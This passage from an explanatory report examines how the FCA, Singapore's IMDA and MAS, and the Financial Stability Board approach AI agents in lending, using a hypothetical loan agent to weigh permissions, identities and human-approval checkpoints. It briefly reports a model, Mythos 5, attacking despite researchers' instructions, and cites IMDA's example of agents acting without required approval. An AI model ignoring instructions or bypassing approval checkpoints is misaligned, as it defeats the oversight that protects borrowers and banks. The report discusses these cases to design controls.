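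The FCA has since published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and its AI Lab. One of its points, O'Hanlon reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026), is that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The examples help managers whose agents resemble one of them. Others still have to guess what counts as good practice, and a manager who fears a personal fine has a reason to have a person sign off on everything, whether or not that stops many bad loans.

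### Services outside the perimeter

The FCA's duties bind authorised firms. A technology company may be able to influence someone's borrowing without needing authorisation, and then neither the Consumer Duty nor the senior managers' rules apply to it.

The line is crossed when an agent stops giving information and starts acting, according to Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. That is a useful rule of thumb, but the perimeter isn't really a test of autonomy. Albu's list of activities that may need authorisation includes financial advice and financial promotions, and a company can do either without moving any money. For an app that helps the loan applicant, the position would probably be as follows:

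| What the app does | Does its provider need FCA permission? |
|---|---|
| Explains how interest works | No |
| Suggests one lender after reading an uploaded payslip | Unclear |
| Connects to the applicant's bank account to read it | Yes, as an information service |
| Passes the applicant's details to a lender for a fee | Yes, as a credit broker |
| Makes the monthly repayments | Probably, as a payment service |

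The FCA has warned companies that calling themselves technology providers doesn't exempt them, and that a product may come to need authorisation as it develops. An app could move down this table through a series of software updates. Offering a regulated service without authorisation is a criminal offence, so unauthorised companies whose products fall in the last three rows risk prosecution.

It doesn't help with the second row, where Mills expects the perimeter to come under pressure first. If the app recommends an expensive loan because the lender pays for the referral, the applicant may have nobody to complain to except the lender, which did nothing wrong. About 26% of consumers in research for the Mills Review trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, and few knew that formal routes to redress wouldn't apply. The FCA expects AI providers to publish clear disclaimers about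 the limits of such advice, which would warn people that they lack protection but not give them any.

Mills recommended that the FCA review the perimeter within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest. The FCA can clarify its guidance, but only the government can change the perimeter. Mills also suggested that the FCA ask for stronger powers over suppliers that many financial firms depend on. The Treasury can already place such a supplier under direct supervision if its failure would threaten the financial system, and the Treasury Committee wants it to do so for the major AI providers. Without such supervision, if a provider's faulty update made lending agents at ten banks misread payslips at the same time, the FCA could question the senior managers at each bank, even though none of them had made the update.

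## Singapore and the Financial Stability Board: guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the country's digital and media industries, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) ten months before the FCA set out its expectations. According to the official announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the framework is the world's first comprehensive guide to help businesses deploy agents responsibly.

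Companies don't have to follow the framework, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. The framework applies to every industry. A Singapore bank that runs version B of the loan would read it alongside guidelines from its supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS).

### What IMDA counts as an agent

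IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It describes agents as systems that usually plan and act over several steps, with some independence, towards a goal that a user has set. Its framework focuses on agents built on language models, while noting that others follow fixed rules. A simple payment script is therefore outside its main focus.

Like Feng and colleagues, IMDA separates what an agent may do from how freely it decides. What an agent may do, which IMDA calls its "action-space", depends on which systems its tools can reach and whether it can only read data or also change it. How freely it decides depends on human involvement and its instructions. An agent that follows a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement, even if nobody approves the work of either.

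A bank could therefore make version B less autonomous without hiring anyone, by writing out exactly how to treat freelance income. But instructions are a weaker control than removing access, because an agent may not follow them. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when AISI's researchers had told it not to.

Some agents operate a computer and browser the way an employee would. To limit such an agent, a bank would have to restrict the account it uses. Choosing the agent's tools one at a time can't limit it, because the browser alone gives it access to almost everything the logged-in user can reach.

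### Permissions and identities

IMDA assesses the risk of an agent's actions using factors such as their scope, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy, all of which are also in the OCC's framework. IMDA recommends limiting the agent's tools and access to outside systems at the planning stage, before anyone has built a process that depends on them.

It also recommends managing agents' identities so that the company can trace and control what each agent does. If the agent in version B logs in under an underwriter's name, the records will show that the underwriter opened the accounts and sent the money, and the bank can't cut off the agent without locking out the underwriter. Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems.

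Separate identities matter more when several agents share the work. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one agent invents an inventory figure and others then order too much or too little. Similarly, in lending, one agent could misread an income figure that five others then use. With separate identities, the bank could see which agent produced the figure, and could let the payment agent send money without letting it read bank statements.

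### Approval at checkpoints

IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent's work impractical at scale. It recommends that companies define significant checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It describes four levels of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues' five, and uses payments to illustrate two of them.

| Level | When a person approves | The $20,000 payout in version B |
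|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every step | Employee approves it, and every step before it |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as any payment | Employee approves it |
| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | Depends on the amount the bank has set |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions later | Nobody approves it |

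At the third level, the loan would go to an employee if the limit were $15,000, but not if it were $25,000. If every loan is for $20,000, the third level handles payments the same way as the second under the lower limit, and the same way as the fourth under the higher one. A supervisor therefore learns very little from the level's name without knowing the limit.

Applied to all six steps of version B, IMDA's test gives roughly these results:

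| Step | Is it high-stakes or hard to undo? | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collects bank statements | Sensitive, but the agent only reads | No, if the agent can open only the applicant's accounts |
| 2. Asks for missing papers | Usually neither | No |
| 3. Obtains the score | No, the bank can run the model again | No |
| 4. Decides | High-stakes for the applicant | Yes, at least for refusals |
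| 5. Sends the contract | Hard to undo once both sides have signed | Yes |
| 6. Pays out | Hard to undo | Yes |

IMDA's examples suggest having an employee approve step 6, the payment. For approved loans, that is late, because the bank has already signed a contract and an employee who spots a mistake may have no legal grounds for withholding the money. It would be better for the employee to approve the loan at the end of step 4, before the bank sends out any contract. Software could then check that the amounts at steps 5 and 6 match what the employee approved, and a person could deal with any mismatch.

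If the employee also reviews refusals at step 4, a person considers every application, and version B becomes similar to TD's mortgage agent. The bank still saves on paperwork but gives up automatic decisions.

A checkpoint also has to work when the agent fails to stop for it. IMDA lists "unauthorised actions" among its five types of risk, and its example is an agent that acts without asking for the approval that company policy requires. The payment system should therefore refuse any payout that lacks an employee's approval.

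IMDA wants companies to audit their human oversight regularly, because automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents become more capable. The bank could plant some wrong files, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and count how many the reviewers stop, since a log of approvals wouldn't be enough.

### Testing the whole task and informing users

IMDA recommends testing an agent before deployment for how accurately it carries out the overall task, whether it follows policy and how it uses its tools. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another, for example by approving the right applicant after reading someone else's bank statement.

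Suppose the bank runs 1,000 test applications. The agent reaches the right result in 970, follows policy in 940 and uses its tools correctly in 955. Each figure looks reasonable, but they don't show how many applications the agent handled correctly in every respect. If the failures all fall on different applications, the number is

1,000 − 30 − 60 − 45 = 865

If the failures overlap as much as possible, 940 applications pass all three tests. The bank has to count the applications that pass all three, because three separate percentages would not distinguish 60 faulty applications from 135.

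Because tests can't anticipate everything, IMDA also recommends introducing an agent gradually, as in Utah's prescription pilot, and monitoring it continuously.

IMDA also gives users some responsibility. A company should at least tell them what the agent can do, which data it can access and what they are responsible for. In version B, the applicant would need to know that an agent is reading the statements and whom to contact about a mistake. Employees need more, including training in how to oversee the agent. IMDA also wants them to keep their basic skills, which matters if underwriters ever have to take over the agent's files.

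### Revisions since January

IMDA calls the framework a living document and updated it on 20 May 2026 after industry feedback. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the update added best practices and case studies of companies applying the framework, including to multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias. Case studies may help a bank more than additional principles would, although companies seldom share the cases that went badly.

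In October, Singapore's digital ministry said that existing guidelines cover the risks of agents but that the government was reviewing its safeguards (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). The minister, Josephine Teo, said that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as systems become more autonomous (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). At that point, nobody had reported a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent on the government's systems.

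### The guidelines for financial firms

MAS, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

Firms should meet the guidelines' expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and staff capability by 7 October 2028. A bank that launches version B today therefore has nearly two years before MAS expects it to meet the life cycle expectations, which deal most directly with how a firm builds, tests and runs its AI. MAS guidelines aren't law, so a firm commits no offence by departing from one, but MAS may take the departure into account when it assesses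 how risky the firm is.

In the draft, MAS proposed that firms assess the risk of each AI use by at least its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a compliance consultancy's guide to the draft, covers the same three factors. For the loan, they might come out like this:

| Factor | Version A: score and underwriter | Version B: agent |
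|---|---|---|
| Impact | Affects whether someone gets credit | The same, plus contracts, payments and customers' data |
| Complexity | One model with a few inputs | A language model, several tools and the same score |
| Reliance | Depends on how closely the underwriter follows the score | High, because nobody reviews the result first |

Version B rates higher on all three. Autonomy increases the bank's reliance on the system, but so does an underwriter who almost never departs from the score. A lender whose underwriters refuse 98% of applicants with a bad score would struggle to claim that it relies on the score only a little.

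Under the draft, firms would assess risk twice, before and after accounting for their controls, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. The second assessment is easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent would wrongly refuse 100 loan applicants, and a bank employee must approve each refusal. If the employee catches 60% of the mistakes, 40 applicants are still wrongly refused. At 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers, about 86 are. A bank that lowers its risk grade because the control exists, without measuring how well it works, would give both cases the same grade.

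MAS's draft guidance says human oversight should take account of automation bias and decision fatigue, and firms should document when people intervene, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*.

Firms must also manage the risks of AI they get from others, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports.

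In July, MAS began working with the financial industry on safeguards for AI agents (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). It also plans to ask financial firms in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

### The Financial Stability Board's consultation

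On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. The first four concern governance across the organisation and help a firm decide whether to adopt an AI technology and at what scale, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The others cover cyber risks and the management of AI systems during their life cycle. The FSB can't require banks to follow these practices, but national regulators often build on its work.

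The FSB warned that autonomous AI brings risks that can "materialise at great speed", as reported in The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work.

The Financial Stability Board's practices seem to suit a mix of limits, monitoring and selective approval better than a requirement to approve every action. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists materiality and risk assessment, performance management and human oversight among the subjects the practices cover. A firm can first assess how much a use of AI matters, then decide how much human attention that use needs.

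Requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes would work poorly in fraud detection. An agent that suspects a thief is using a stolen card has to act within seconds, and an employee who took two minutes to approve a freeze would usually be too late. The bank could let the agent freeze the card, which staff can reverse, but require a person to approve closing the customer's account.

Comments were due by 22 July. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, welcomed the consultation and the FSB's leadership. Certavixx, the technology supplier, argued against rules based on the type of technology. Both have a commercial interest in the result, and neither represents the customers who would bear some of the losses.

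The GFMA addressed its letter to Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, who chairs the FSB committee responsible for the work, and Ho Hern Shin, who leads its group on AI. The Federal Reserve had excluded agents from its model guidance less than two months before the FSB's consultation included them. The FSB does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

### Who chooses the checkpoints

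IMDA lets each company define its own checkpoints. A bank could therefore put them where they cost it least or protect its own money, and leave customers with less protection.

Invented figures for version B show the incentive. The agent approves 140 applications an hour and refuses 60. It gets 1% of each group wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of those mistakes. A wrong payout costs the bank $5,000, while a wrong refusal costs it $800 in lost profit. Each reviewer costs $50 an hour.

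| Checkpoint | Reviewers needed | Cost per hour | Bank's losses avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payouts, five minutes each | 12 | $600 | 140 × 0.01 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $4,200 |
| Refusals, ten minutes each | 10 | $500 | 60 × 0.01 × 0.6 × $800 = $288 |

A bank that considers only its own costs would review payouts but not refusals. About three applicants per eight-hour day would then lose loans that the checkpoint on refusals would have saved.

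The main reply is that the bank knows its own process better than a regulator does. A regulator that wrote one list of checkpoints for every agent would probably include many trivial ones, and people who approve trivial requests all day tend to stop reading them. The list would also go out of date whenever a bank rearranged its steps.

IMDA's framework calls for approval of high-stakes actions, and the risks it lists include unfair actions, with grants and hiring among the examples. This test isn't based on the company's costs either, so a bank that didn't require approval for refusals because they cost it little would struggle to show that it had followed the framework.

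The reply is convincing for payouts, where the bank bears the loss and so has a strong reason to choose well. It is weaker for refusals, because the framework is voluntary and applicants can't see where the bank has put its checkpoints. A regulator could address this without designing the whole process. It could set one checkpoint by law, as California did when it allowed only clinicians to make insurers' medical denials, or require each bank to record which high-stakes actions go ahead without approval, why, and who bears the loss if they are wrong. MAS could ask about both options when it consults on agents in 2027.
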